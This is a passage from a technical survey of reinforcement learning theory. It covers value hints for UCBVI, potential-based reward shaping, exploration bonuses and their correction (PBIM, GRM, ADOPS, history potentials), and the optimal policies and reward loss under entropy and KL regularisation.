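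The guarantee is loose. The proof allows the agent to try the first step left about 21 million times, multiplied by a logarithm, although far fewer tries would do in a corridor without randomness. The new bound also contains the factor β · max Ṽ, which the best bound for plain UCBVI lacks. That bound is about H√(SAK) if the same cell at two different steps counts as two states, as it does for Gupta and colleagues. The factor is only 1.05 in the corridor, so the reduction is still 26%. In a task with rewards at every step, the factor can be as large as H, and the new bound is then better only if the hint removes nearly all the states.

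### The experiments

Gupta and colleagues tested the method in three small deterministic mazes: an open grid of size 8, a 10-by-10 maze with one corridor, and a 10-by-20 maze in which the agent starts in the middle and half the corridor is useless. They made the hints by multiplying V* in each state by a random factor, drawn from ranges of 0.8 to 1.2, 0.5 to 1.5 and 0.1 to 1.9.

UCBVI-Shaped had the lowest regret in all three mazes. The version with only the cap usually came second, ahead of plain UCBVI and the version with only the scaled bonus. As the theory predicts, the gain was much larger in the maze with a useless half than in the one with a single corridor. In the open grid, poorer hints made little difference unless they were very poor, but they slowed learning considerably in the corridors, where few paths lead to the goal.

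These tests are better evidence for the mechanism than for the bound. Each result is a curve averaged over only three runs. The tests also used a simplified bonus, with a scale of 0.1 chosen by search. The hints are labelled β = 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9, but a hint that is a tenth of V* in some state needs β = 10 to satisfy the theorem's assumption.

### Where the hint comes from, and what happens when it is wrong

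Gupta and colleagues suggest basing the hint on the distance to the goal, values learned in a simulator, or a rough path from a motion planner. A distance measured as if there were no walls never overestimates the number of steps needed, so the hint is optimistic, as the method requires. But if each step gives a reward of −1, all values are negative. Multiplying the hint by β then lowers the limit instead of raising it, so the designer must first shift the rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

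The limit must also hold in every state. If the hint is a tenth of the true value in one state and accurate everywhere else, β has to be 10, and the hint then rules out very little.

Choosing too small a β is worse. If a maze has a short route worth 0.6 and a separate long route worth 0.4, and the cap on the short route is 0.3, the agent will settle on the long route and lose 0.2 on every attempt. Unlike the bonus, the cap does not fade with experience, so further training does not correct the mistake. When Gupta and colleagues added random noise with a variance of up to 1 to the hint, regret rose but stayed below that of plain UCBVI. This was a fairly mild test, because they ran it in the corridor maze, which offers few alternative routes.

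The agent can also learn β during training. Several copies of the algorithm run with β = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and a selection method gives more attempts to the copies that earn more reward. In the experiments this worked about as well as knowing β, except when the hint was poor. The guarantee is much weaker, though. If the regret with the right β is C√K, the bound with N candidates is about C²√(NK). C contains √S_rem, so C² contains S_rem, which is 20 in the corridor. The corresponding term for an agent without a hint is √40 ≈ 6.3, so the bound for learning β is worse than the bound for using no hint.

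### Whether this is reward shaping

UCBVI-Shaped uses the hint only to change a bonus that fades and a cap on the estimates, and never adds it to the reward as a separate term. When Gupta and colleagues tried adding a misleading hint to the reward, the agent got stuck, whereas UCBVI-Shaped reached the goal. This result favours their algorithm, but the algorithms that practitioners use with hand-made rewards usually have neither the bonus nor the cap, so the theorem does not explain why ordinary shaping so often works.

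Others have added true potential-based rewards to algorithms that explore systematically. *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) adapts shaping to agents that learn the transition probabilities, as UCBVI does. For R-max, one such agent, the potential must be admissible, meaning that it never underestimates V*. Gupta and colleagues place the same condition on their hint when β = 1. *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model based RL* describes how R-max can learn an admissible potential while it explores, by assuming that nothing blocks its path.

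Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, proved a regret bound for Q-UCB, a form of Q-learning with count-based bonuses, when it receives potential-based rewards and the potential is at least V*. The bound for plain Q-UCB contains a term proportional to H⁶/Δ for each action that is worse than the best by a gap Δ. Shaping reduces this term to H⁵/Δ for the actions that the potential rules out, but the bound still sums over the same states. AMB, another form of Q-learning, achieves H⁵/Δ for every suboptimal action without using a potential. Li and colleagues also use the potential to scale the bonus and cap the values, so their theorem does not isolate the effect of the shaping reward.

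Li and colleagues obtain the potential from recordings of other agents, which may have seen things that the learner cannot. In their example of a walking robot, a stable posture has a true value of 5.5 and an unstable one 5.0. Standard estimates from a skilled demonstrator's recordings are 10 for both, because the demonstrator could see how to recover. Estimates from an unskilled demonstrator's recordings are −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, which is the wrong order. Li and colleagues instead assume the best possible outcome whenever the demonstrator chose a different action. This gives 9.5 and 9.0, which are too high but in the right order.

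### Advice about actions

*Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) assumes that the agent receives a prediction of Q*(s, a) for every action. If the prediction does not underestimate the value of the best action in any state, the regret bound depends on a *fooling set* instead of the full set of state-action pairs. The fooling set contains the inferior actions whose predicted value is at least the true value of the best action, and the best actions whose value the prediction overestimates.

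Reward predictions can be accurate for almost every action and still not reduce exploration. Suppose one of A actions earns 1 and the others earn 1 − Δ. Predicting 1 − Δ for every action is wrong only about the best one, but it does not help to find that action, so regret still grows in proportion to A/Δ. If the one wrong prediction is for an inferior action instead, regret is only about 1/Δ.

Unlike UCBVI-Shaped, their algorithm has a safeguard against bad predictions. It first explores without relying on them, for a time set by a parameter λ. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the regret bound for arbitrary predictions by 10. If the predictions satisfy the condition, the same change reduces the part of the bound that depends on all the states to a tenth, and the rest of the bound depends only on the fooling set.

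Gupta and colleagues argue that this approach can reduce the number of actions that matter but not the number of states. That is true if the predictions overestimate the best action in every state, since each state then contributes at least one pair to the fooling set, but with exact predictions the fooling set can be empty. In the corridor, a prediction 5% too high leaves about one pair per cell. If the useless half had 1,000 cells, the fooling set would grow to about 1,020 pairs, while UCBVI-Shaped would still have 20 cells with two actions each.

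### Solving a simpler task first

A designer who cannot guess V* may still be able to describe a simplified version of the task. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) group the states into larger units, such as the rooms of a building, and solve the small task of moving between them. They then use the value of each room as the potential of every position in it.

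The method keeps the potential at the state where an attempt ends, because setting it to zero would give all failed attempts the same return. Keeping it can change the best policy, so a second learner trains on the same experience with only the task reward. This second learner provably converges to the optimal policy if its algorithm can learn from another policy's actions.

Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, show that the second learner is unnecessary in some tasks. If the only aim is to reach a goal, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that get there within the time limit. They also prove that a potential close to V* reduces the number of rounds needed to solve a task with known transition probabilities, though this saves computation rather than experience. In policy-gradient methods, the potential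 acts as a baseline, a number subtracted from the returns to make the gradient less noisy. None of these results bounds regret or the number of states the agent must visit.

Their evidence for faster learning comes from experiments on three Atari games. For each game, they wrote a simplified version without the enemies or obstacles, solved it, and used the resulting values to shape the rewards of a DQN agent that read the console's memory. Over ten runs per game, shaping improved learning in all three. In Q*bert, the shaped agent needed about a quarter of the experience to match a standard DQN that learned from the screen. It did far better than the standard DQN in Venture, where rewards are rare, but did not catch up with it in Freeway, where the simplified game was just an empty road. The Q*bert comparison counts only experience in the real game, not the work of writing and solving the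 simplified version, which has 1,172,830 states.

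## Exploration bonuses and what they do to the optimal policy

Unlike the hints discussed so far, an exploration bonus uses no knowledge of where the reward lies, so its formula can be the same in every task. In a maze, a potential based on the distance to the exit favours steps towards it, while a novelty bonus favours whatever the agent has tried least, including dead ends.

### Counts, surprise and information

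A count-based bonus shrinks as the agent makes more visits to state s, a number written N(s). Common forms are α/N(s) and α/√N(s), where α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 1 and the square root, the first visit earns a bonus of 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Exact counts are little use in a video game where the same screen seldom appears twice. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues therefore introduced pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar states.

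In the curiosity method that Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, the agent trains a model to predict the next state and receives a bonus proportional to the squared prediction error, so surprising transitions earn a larger bonus. In random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, a fixed network with random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The second network makes large errors on states unlike those it has trained on, so its error is a rough measure of novelty.

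Information gain is the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about the transition probabilities. It can differ sharply from surprise. An agent that knows a coin is fair still guesses half the flips wrong, but learns nothing from them.

### How a bonus can change the best policy

Potential-based rewards add the same amount to every policy's return, but exploration bonuses don't, because an agent can usually collect more of them by taking longer. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that E3B and NovelD, two bonuses for novelty within a single attempt, are not potential-based, so either may alter the optimal policy.

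Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, worked out when a bonus makes an agent procrastinate. In their test task, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. It also earns α/n for its nth step on a tile in the current attempt. If the goal is one step away and the agent has already spent n steps on its tile, it gains by waiting t more steps whenever

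α [ 1/(n+1) + γ/(n+2) + … + γᵗ⁻¹/(n+t) ] > 1 − γᵗ

The left side is the bonus for waiting, and the right side is the value lost by reaching the goal later. With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.02, a delay of one step loses 0.005, while the second step on a tile adds a bonus of 0.01 and the third adds about 0.0067. An agent that has just arrived on the last tile therefore does best to wait there for two steps.

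Random noise can completely distract an agent that gets a bonus for surprise. When Burda and colleagues placed a screen of random images in a simulated maze, such an agent stayed to watch it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) reproduced this "noisy TV" problem with eight cells in a row, numbered 0 to 7. The agent starts in cell 0, and only cell 7 gives a reward. In cells 1 and 2, an extra action, "watch TV", moves the agent to one of those two cells at random. The bonus is η/2 times the distance between the predicted cell and the actual one.

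The agent's model predicts every other move correctly after seeing it once. Its predictions for the TV are off by one cell half the time, so the average bonus for watching stays at η/4 per step however long the agent watches. With η at 4 or more, a Q-learning agent reliably settled on watching the TV and collected almost none of the real reward.

RND would eventually stop rewarding a screen that flips between a few images, but it would keep rewarding one that always showed new images. A count bonus can also steer the agent away from information it needs. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a task in which one action at the start reveals an unknown fact about the transition probabilities and the others reveal nothing about it. Every policy that maximises the count bonus over any horizon of at least 64 steps skips the revealing action.

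### Bonuses that fade

If the counts cover the agent's whole training, the bonus fades and eventually does no harm. Suppose the agent has visited every state at least N times and the bonus is α/√N(s). From then on, no policy can collect more than

α / [ (1−γ)√N ]

in discounted bonuses. Once this is smaller than the gap Δ between the best policy and the next best deterministic one, the bonus can no longer change which policy is best. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, that takes 10,000 visits to every state. In a task with 1,000 states, the agent needs at least ten million steps, and if training stops earlier it may end with a policy that still chases novelty. The bonus in UCBVI fades in the same way.

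When the counts reset with every attempt, as in DoorKey, the bonus never fades over training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that persistent bonuses can keep an agent exploring what it already understands and bias its final policy. The designer can multiply the bonus by a factor that decreases over time, as PIES does with advice, but must guess when the agent has explored enough.

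### Repaying the bonus within each attempt

Forbes and colleagues remove the need to wait by making the agent repay its bonuses before the attempt ends. Let F_t be the bonus at step t of an attempt with N steps, and let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t onwards. Then

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}

This is potential-based shaping with Φ_t = −U_t, so any bonus already has the right form. The difficulty is that the total, −Φ₀ = U₀, depends on what the agent does during the attempt. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the bonuses as usual and replaces the bonus for the last step with a charge for all the earlier ones:

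F′_{N−1} = −[ F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ ]

Dividing each bonus by a power of γ offsets the discounting that occurs before the bonus is subtracted. In a three-step episode with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 on the first two steps, the amount subtracted on the third step is 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35. Discounted to the start, this is 1.9, which equals the discounted value of the two bonuses (1 + 0.9).

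The guarantee requires that episodes end and that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes afterwards. Then any bonus the agent earns from step t onwards cancels out by the end of the episode, leaving only the deduction for earlier bonuses, whose discounted value the agent can no longer change. Count-based, curiosity and RND bonuses qualify, but empowerment doesn't, because it rewards a state for how much the agent's later actions could influence the environment.

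Because exploration bonuses are positive, PBIM gives the last step of an episode a large negative reward, and the agent may at first learn to avoid states near the end. A normalised version prevents this by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus.

Generalised reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when the agent repays:

F′_t = F_t − Σ_{i≤t} m(t, i) · F_i / γᵗ⁻ⁱ

Here m(t, i) is the fraction of the bonus from step i that GRM subtracts at step t. The fractions for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the attempt, and GRM must not subtract any of a bonus before the agent receives it. Subtracting each bonus immediately cancels it, and subtracting them all on the last step gives PBIM. Forbes and colleagues proved that GRM covers every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policies. In the experiments, GRM subtracted each bonus after a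 fixed delay, or at the end of the attempt if that came sooner.

The table shows their DoorKey results for α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, with attempts cut off at 640 steps.

| Training reward | Steps per attempt at the end of training | Training steps to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 635 | did not converge |
| Uncorrected bonus | 61 | 2.9 million |
| PBIM | 636 | did not converge |
| PBIM, normalised | 52 | 1.7 million |
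| GRM, 10-step delay | 38 | 1.2 million |
| GRM, 10-step delay, normalised | 37 | 1.5 million |
| GRM, 1-step delay | 635 | did not converge |
| GRM, 1-step delay, normalised | 36 | 2.6 million |

With the uncorrected bonus, the agent solved the task but took about 24 steps too many. The best corrections avoided these extra steps, but with two of the others the agent never learned the task. Forbes and colleagues explain that when the correction is delayed by one step, successive bonuses are often nearly equal, so the bonus and its correction sum to about −F(1−γ)/γ, a small penalty that is largest where novelty is greatest. The results appear to come from one training run per row, with 16 copies of the task in parallel, so small differences between rows mean little.

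Forbes and colleagues attribute PBIM's success to subtracting the bonuses late, which makes it hard for the agent to discover that they are worth nothing overall. In an easier setting with γ = 0.99, normalised PBIM took slightly longer than the uncorrected bonus (1.7 million steps against 1.5 million). They suggest that the agent had learned to ignore the bonuses before it fully solved the task.

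### Correcting a bonus only where it misleads

In 2025 Forbes and colleagues tested these fixes on Montezuma's Revenge, where an episode can last 4,500 steps. At γ = 0.99, PBIM multiplies a bonus from the first step of such an episode by about 4 × 10¹⁹ and subtracts the result on the last step. The agent almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored a point.

They therefore developed action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which adjusts a bonus only when it would make a worse action look as good as the current policy, or a good action look worse than it. The agent keeps separate estimates for the task reward (V_E and Q_E) and for the bonuses (V_I). ADOPS adds a correction F₂ to the bonus F:

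if Q_E < V_E: F₂ = min( 0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F − ε )

if Q_E ≥ V_E: F₂ = max( 0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F )

where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose that in some state V_E is 5 and V_I is 2, so the current policy is worth 7 in all. An action with a Q_E of only 4 earns a bonus of 3 and leads to a state where γV_I(s′) is 1. Its total of 8 would make it look better than the current policy, so ADOPS subtracts just over 1. If the bonus were 1, the total would be 6, and ADOPS would leave the bonus alone.

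ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end, and it allows bonuses that depend on later actions. The proof instead assumes that value estimates are accurate and that the algorithm never settles on a policy if changing its action in one state would clearly improve it. Value estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested ADOPES, a version that phases in the correction gradually.

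All the agents in the next table used RND. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

| Method | Runs | Score compared with uncorrected RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, with and without normalisation | 1 each | never scored |
| GRM, 1-step delay, normalised | 10 | lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, 1-step delay | 10 | lower (p = 0.031) |
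| PIES | 20 | lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher, but not reported as significant |
| ADOPES | 20 | higher (p = 0.038) |

PIES did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. Both versions of ADOPS clearly beat PIES. The evidence that ADOPES beats the uncorrected bonus is weaker, because the p-value is for the best of three variants. Forbes and colleagues kept the default size for the RND bonus, and a variant of ADOPES with half that size learned faster. Some of the advantage might therefore disappear against a better-tuned bonus.

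The formula may explain why ADOPS keeps the agent exploring. Before the agent has found any reward, Q_E is about zero for every action, and so is V_E. The correction then raises actions of below-average novelty to the average and leaves the more novel ones above it, so the agent still prefers them.

### Making knowledge part of the state

An agent that has ruled out half a maze is better off than before, even if it is back where it started. Lidayan and colleagues account for this with a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose state includes the agent's position s and its entire history h. A policy for this MDP is a complete learning algorithm, since it chooses each action from everything the agent has experienced. The best such algorithm earns the most reward on average over a known distribution of tasks, including reward earned while still learning.

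If h₀ is the history at the start, the best achievable value splits into two parts:

V(s, h) = [ V(s, h) − V(s, h₀) ] + V(s, h₀)

The bracketed expression is the value of information, which is how much the agent's experience has changed its prospects from s. The last term is the value of opportunity, which is what s would be worth to an agent with only its initial beliefs.

In Lidayan and colleagues' example, a caterpillar on a weed can eat for a reward of 21 per step. Moving to a nearby bush carries a penalty of 5. The bush has a 10% chance of yielding 150 per step and otherwise yields nothing. At γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while checking the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600. Many standard algorithms plan as if they will follow one fixed policy whatever they find. They value moving to the bush permanently at 280, which is less than 420, so they stay on the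 weed and never check the bush.

If the caterpillar could find out what the bush holds without leaving the weed, its expected return would rise by 62.5 on average. Bad news has negative value under this definition, because learning that the bush is empty lowers the value of the weed from 600 to 420.

Novelty bonuses approximate the value of information for algorithms that overlook it, while hints such as the distance to a goal correct their estimates of the value of opportunity. A bonus misleads the agent when it poorly approximates the value it is meant to represent. For example, a bonus for prediction error rewards an agent for watching a TV that shows random noise, because the noise is unpredictable, even though the information has no value.

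Lidayan and colleagues then define potentials on histories:

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

One example is the number of different states the agent has visited during training. With γ = 0.99 and 20 states visited, the agent receives 0.99 × 21 − 20 = 0.79 for entering a new state and 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.20 for entering one it has already visited. The difference is always 0.99, but both rewards fall as the count rises. After 100 states, the agent receives −0.01 for entering a new state and −1 for entering a visited one.

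Their first theorem concerns meta-learning, in which an outer process improves a learning algorithm by testing it on many tasks. The best algorithm for the shaped rewards is guaranteed to be the best for the original rewards, under any distribution of tasks, if and only if the added reward has this potential-based form. The proof of sufficiency again uses a telescoping sum, in which every term cancels except −φ(h₀).

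One experiment used a choice between two levers that pay out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, with ten pulls per task. The potential was the number of pulls of whichever lever paid out first. Shaping with this potential helped the outer process find good algorithms sooner, and the process still reached the optimal one. Using the same number directly as a reward produced an algorithm that stuck with the first lever to pay out, even when that lever had the lower probability of paying out.

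The second theorem covers ordinary learning, where the agent looks for the policy with the highest return per attempt. Over an attempt of N steps starting at training step t, the shaping rewards add up to

γᴺφ(h_{t+N}) − φ(h_t)

The first term depends on the policy, so shaping can change which policy is best. But if φ is bounded and never decreases during training, it converges. So for any ε > 0, there is a point in training after which the policy with the highest shaped return is within ε of optimal on the task reward. The theorem does not determine when that point comes.

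The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If one ends early, the agent must receive the shaping rewards for the missing steps all at once. Otherwise, an agent that had visited all 400 states of a grid would lose 4 units of reward on every further step, so it would have a reason to end the episode early.

Lidayan and colleagues tried three rewards in Mountain Car. Rewarding distance from the bottom of the valley taught the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential was safe but did not help. Using a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, which never decreases, helped the agent learn to reach the goal sooner.

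They also fixed the curiosity bonus in the noisy TV task. The new bonus combined an ordinary potential for novelty with a history potential that tracked the model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of moves, which watching TV cannot keep raising. The agent found the real reward faster than an agent with no bonus. But the novelty potential was 0 in the starting cell, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four, so it also guided the agent towards the goal. The history potential also helped on its own, which is better evidence for the method.

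### What a preserved optimum is worth

Bahrpeyma stresses that a safe shaping reward is not necessarily helpful. Making an exploration bonus safe can also make it less helpful. If every policy earns the same total bonus in each episode, an agent that evaluates whole episodes correctly gains nothing by exploring. PBIM and GRM can therefore encourage exploration only while the agent's estimates are still wrong.

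The potentials of Lidayan and colleagues give the agent a real incentive to discover new states for a time. In attempts of 50 steps at γ = 0.99, discovering one more state adds 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, to the shaped return. Because of this added term, their guarantee for ordinary learning holds only eventually and approximately. Over 1,000 steps, the term shrinks to about 0.00004 per state, and the agent then has to rely on the immediate rewards for new states.

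A repair also helps more when the uncorrected bonus does more damage. In the noisy TV task, the agent lost nearly all its reward because of the bonus. On a short path beside a cliff, Forbes and colleagues found that Q-learning alone needed about 500 attempts to find the best route, while an agent with an uncorrected RND bonus needed about 4,000 to earn similar rewards. When they lengthened the path, the final policies with uncorrected RND took at most about one step more than the best policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, the uncorrected bonus outperformed every repair that removed it or offset it with later penalties.

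Some designers can avoid the choice by adding a second learner that trains on the task reward alone, as Cipollone and colleagues did. That learner can still learn only from what the exploring agent finds.

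## Entropy and KL regularisation and the policies they make optimal

A count-based exploration bonus fades as the agent gains experience, but a regulariser usually stays in the objective until training ends. The regularised agent therefore learns the soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward and regulariser together. For entropy bonuses and KL penalties, this policy has an explicit formula, and theorists have worked out how much less task reward it earns than a policy that maximises task reward alone.

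### The soft-optimal policy

With a KL penalty towards a reference policy π_ref, the agent maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − τ log [ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ] ) ]

Take a single choice first, between actions worth Q(a). Write KL(π ‖ π_ref) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, let Z be the average of exp(Q(a)/τ) over actions drawn from π_ref, and define

π_τ(a) = π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z

Taking logarithms of this definition and substituting for log π_ref turns the objective into

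Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π_τ)

The term τ log Z is the same for every policy, and the other term is zero only if π equals π_τ. So π_τ is the only optimal policy, and its regularised value is τ log Z. For levers worth 1 and 0, a uniform reference and τ = 0.5, the weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and 1. The agent pulls the better lever 88% of the time, and the regularised value is 0.717, which lies between the levers' average of 0.5 and their maximum of 1. The value τ log Z approaches the average at high temperatures and the maximum at low ones.

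In a task with many steps, τ log Z takes the place of the maximum in the Bellman equation. The result is the soft Bellman equation:

Q_τ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V_τ(s′) ]

V_τ(s) = τ log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp( Q_τ(s, a)/τ )

and the soft-optimal policy is

π_τ(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( [Q_τ(s, a) − V_τ(s)]/τ )

Since V_τ(s) is the same for every action, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(Q_τ/τ). An action the reference policy never takes has probability zero, whatever its reward. An entropy bonus gives the same formulas without the factor π_ref.

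The single-choice identity also extends to sequential problems. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the result that any policy π falls short of the best regularised value by exactly τ times the discounted sum of KL(π ‖ π_τ) over the states that π visits. Near π_τ, this divergence grows with the square of the error in the action probabilities, which helps explain why regularised problems can be faster to optimise and need fewer samples.

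If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the formula also applies to whole trajectories. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the optimal policy with an entropy bonus then produces each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(return/τ). With a KL penalty, this weight is multiplied by the trajectory's probability under the reference policy. A language model writing a response fits this case, because adding a given token to the text always has the same result.

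Weighting attempts in this way goes wrong when outcomes are random, because it treats good luck as something the agent can choose. Suppose a safe lever gives a reward of 0.6, and a risky one gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. At τ = 0.1, the soft-optimal policy under an entropy bonus pulls the risky lever 27% of the time. Multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(return/τ) would put 96% of the weight on the risky lever.

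Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, derive the soft Bellman equation differently. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The expected reward is linear in these frequencies and the KL penalty is convex in them, so finding the best regularised policy is a convex optimisation problem. Its dual, a companion problem whose unknowns are the values of the states, consists of the soft Bellman equation. They work with average reward per step but note that the argument also applies to discounted tasks. They also list earlier uses of such equations in risk-sensitive control and in models of imperfect human decisions.

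### Other regularisers

Entropy and KL terms are special cases of a theory by Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. They subtract a function Ω of the action probabilities in each state, and require only that Ω be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The maximum in the Bellman equation then becomes

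Ω*(Q) = max over π of [ Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − Ω(π) ]

a smoothed maximum that τ log Z illustrates. As with the ordinary equation, each application of the right-hand side shrinks the error by at least a factor γ. The equation therefore has one solution, and exactly one policy is optimal for the regularised task. Without a regulariser, many policies can tie.

The choice of Ω affects the optimal policy. One alternative, the negative Tsallis entropy, is half the sum of the squared probabilities, minus a constant. With two levers that give rewards of 1 and 0 and a regularisation strength of τ, the optimal policy pulls the better lever with probability ½ + 1/(2τ), capped at 1. When τ is 1 or less, it always pulls the better lever, so regularisation doesn't reduce the expected reward. Under an entropy bonus, the worse lever keeps some probability at every temperature.

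Geist and colleagues also bounded how errors build up when an algorithm solves the regularised equation only approximately. They got the same bound as for ordinary tasks. They say this justifies using regularised algorithms but does not explain why the algorithms do well in practice.

### Potentials cancel within each state

Potential-based shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged because the shaping rewards telescope along every path. The soft Bellman equation gives the same result state by state. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that shaping lowers both Q_τ(s, a) and V_τ(s) by Φ(s). The policy depends only on Q_τ(s, a) − V_τ(s), so the shift cancels. If the two levers worth 1 and 0 are in a state with potential 3, their shaped values are −2 and −3. At τ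 = 0.5, both weights are multiplied by e⁻⁶, so their ratio is still e². The same argument works for any Ω in Geist and colleagues' theory, since adding a constant to every Q-value in a state adds the same constant to the smoothed maximum.

The converse is stronger than in ordinary tasks. In those tasks, some rewards that are not potential-based leave the optimal policy unchanged, such as a small bonus for every action that was already optimal. With a KL penalty, this bonus changes the policy. For example, raising the better lever's reward from 1 to 1.1 at τ = 0.5 raises the probability of choosing it from 88% to 90%.

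In general, suppose rewards r and r′ have the same soft-optimal policy, with values V and V′ and Q-functions Q and Q′. The formula for the policy then forces Q′ − V′ = Q − V for every action. Setting Φ = V − V′ and solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward gives

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Φ(s′) ] − Φ(s)

So even in a single known task, only potential-based changes to the expected reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. Adamczyk and colleagues take this half of the theorem from a 2021 result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch.

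Adamczyk and colleagues also show how to reuse the solution to an earlier task. If π_τ is soft-optimal for reward r, an agent can solve a new task with reward r̃ by training only on the difference r̃ − r, with π_τ as the reference policy, because π_τ already accounts for r. For the two levers at τ = 0.5, suppose the new rewards are 1 and 2, which differ from the old rewards by 0 and 2. Multiplying the old probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119 by 1 and e⁴ gives a ratio of 1 to 7.39, the same as solving the new task from scratch.

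### How much task reward the agent gives up

Let J(π) be the expected discounted task reward of a policy, and let D(π) be the expected discounted sum of its KL divergences from the reference along the path it takes. If π* is optimal for the task reward alone, then, because π_τ maximises J − τD,

J(π*) − τD(π*) ≤ J(π_τ) − τD(π_τ) ≤ J(π_τ)

and therefore

J(π*) − J(π_τ) ≤ τD(π*)

Geist and colleagues show that, for any regulariser whose value stays between two limits L and U, the loss from regularisation is at most (U − L)/(1−γ). For an entropy bonus with weight τ and |A| actions, this is τ log|A|/(1−γ). Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give this entropy bound, which is linear in τ, as the standard one.

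For a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0 with a uniform reference, the loss equals the probability of choosing the worse action, 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)), and the linear bound is τ log 2.

| Temperature τ | Actual loss | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.347 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.069 |

At τ = 0.1 the bound is more than a thousand times too high because the proof drops the term τD(π_τ), the penalty on the soft-optimal policy. At low temperatures this policy is almost the same as π*, so their penalties are almost equal. Keeping the term would lower the bound from 0.069 to 0.00005, but computing it requires knowing π_τ.

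Müller and Cayci proved that in any finite task, as τ decreases, the loss eventually shrinks much faster than τ, roughly like exp(−Δ/τ). Δ is the smallest gap, V*(s) − Q*(s, a), between the best action and a non-optimal one in any state.

Their proof follows the soft-optimal policy as 1/τ increases. The logarithm of each action's probability changes at a rate equal to the action's advantage, which is how much more task reward it brings than the current policy's average action. Once the policy is nearly optimal, a non-optimal action has an advantage of about −Δ or lower, so its probability falls at least about as fast as exp(−Δ/τ). The linear bound limits how far the advantages can be from their final values along the way. Adding up these errors contributes a factor of (1/τ) to the power D(π*), and the upper bound on the loss is proportional to

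(1/τ)^D(π*) · exp(−Δ/τ)

For the two actions at τ = 0.1, the full bound is 0.0012. Müller and Cayci also proved a lower bound that has the same Δ in the exponent and differs from this one only by a power of 1/τ and constants, so the exponent cannot be improved.

Δ depends on the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not on the reference policy. Because Δ is a minimum over all states, a near-tie between actions in one obscure state can determine the rate for the whole task, even though choosing the wrong action there reduces the return only slightly.

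The exponential rate applies to a fixed task as τ falls, and does not guarantee a small loss at a given τ. For any temperature τ, there is a choice between two actions, with rewards about 1.28τ apart, on which the soft-optimal policy loses about 0.28τ in expected reward. A linear bound that holds for all tasks therefore cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

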